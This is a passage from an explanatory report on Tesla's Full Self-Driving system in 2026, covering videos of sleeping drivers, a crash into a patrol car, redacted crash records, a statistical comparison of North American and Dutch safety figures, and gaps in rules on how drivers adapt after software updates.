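In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the transportation secretary what NHTSA was doing about people who sleep in moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that his letter cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from that year. One owner told NBC that as the system had improved, "the taboo has fallen away". We would expect this if drivers adapted to better software, but we cannot tell from the videos how common sleeping at the wheel is or whether it is increasing.

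A month later, on 13 October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. His statement is so far the main evidence that the system was in use, and the car's data could confirm or contradict it. If he was right, the monitor did not wake him or stop the car in time.

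In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in federal records. A system may have been on during a crash without causing it, and Tesla has redacted much of the information that would help establish the cause. Popa describes two other fatal crashes, in which Teslas had stopped in live motorway lanes. In both cases, Tesla blacked out the account of what happened and the software version. Without the version, outside researchers cannot tell whether crashes became more common after a particular update.

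### Comparing safety claims

Tesla reports one serious collision per 9.7 million kilometres driven with FSD in North America, but this figure has the weaknesses described earlier, chiefly that drivers choose where to use the system. The European data are more limited. TechCentral.ie reports that, according to the Dutch, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered around 24 million kilometres with the system by June "without any relevant incidents".

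It is unclear which incidents count as relevant. If the phrase means serious collisions, cars with Tesla's North American rate would average about 2.5 over that distance, and would have none about 8% of the time by chance. Zero collisions in 24 million kilometres is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as one per 8 million kilometres. So the Dutch record is encouraging, but it can't show that the European version is safer than the American one, and it provides almost no evidence about rarer events such as deaths.

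ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* applies the stricter test of whether the system makes driving safer than the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires, such as automatic braking. It argues that independent research has found no such benefit. This is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to allow the system, because a Tesla with FSD may crash less often than an average car thanks to its automatic brakes, which work just as well when the driver steers.

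ETSC also cites a June Reuters report that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. Even accurate crash rates would not show whether drivers had become less vigilant.

### Do any rules cover adaptation after an update?

The public record of these approvals and investigations shows no rule requiring manufacturers to track how drivers adapt after a software update. In Europe, an authority tests each update before release and can refuse it, according to TechCentral.ie. These tests can catch an update that suddenly makes a car drive worse, but they are much less likely to catch the danger when a car drives better for months and its owners gradually stop watching. The testers are trained to pay attention, and they finish before owners begin to adapt.

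The requests in NHTSA's letter to Tesla come closest to covering the missing evidence. NHTSA asks for Tesla's studies of how quickly drivers react, its assessment of how the design keeps them engaged, and the expected and actual effect of relevant updates on crashes. It also asks which kinds of misuse Tesla considered and what Tesla did about them. But the requests cover only one company in one investigation, and Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.
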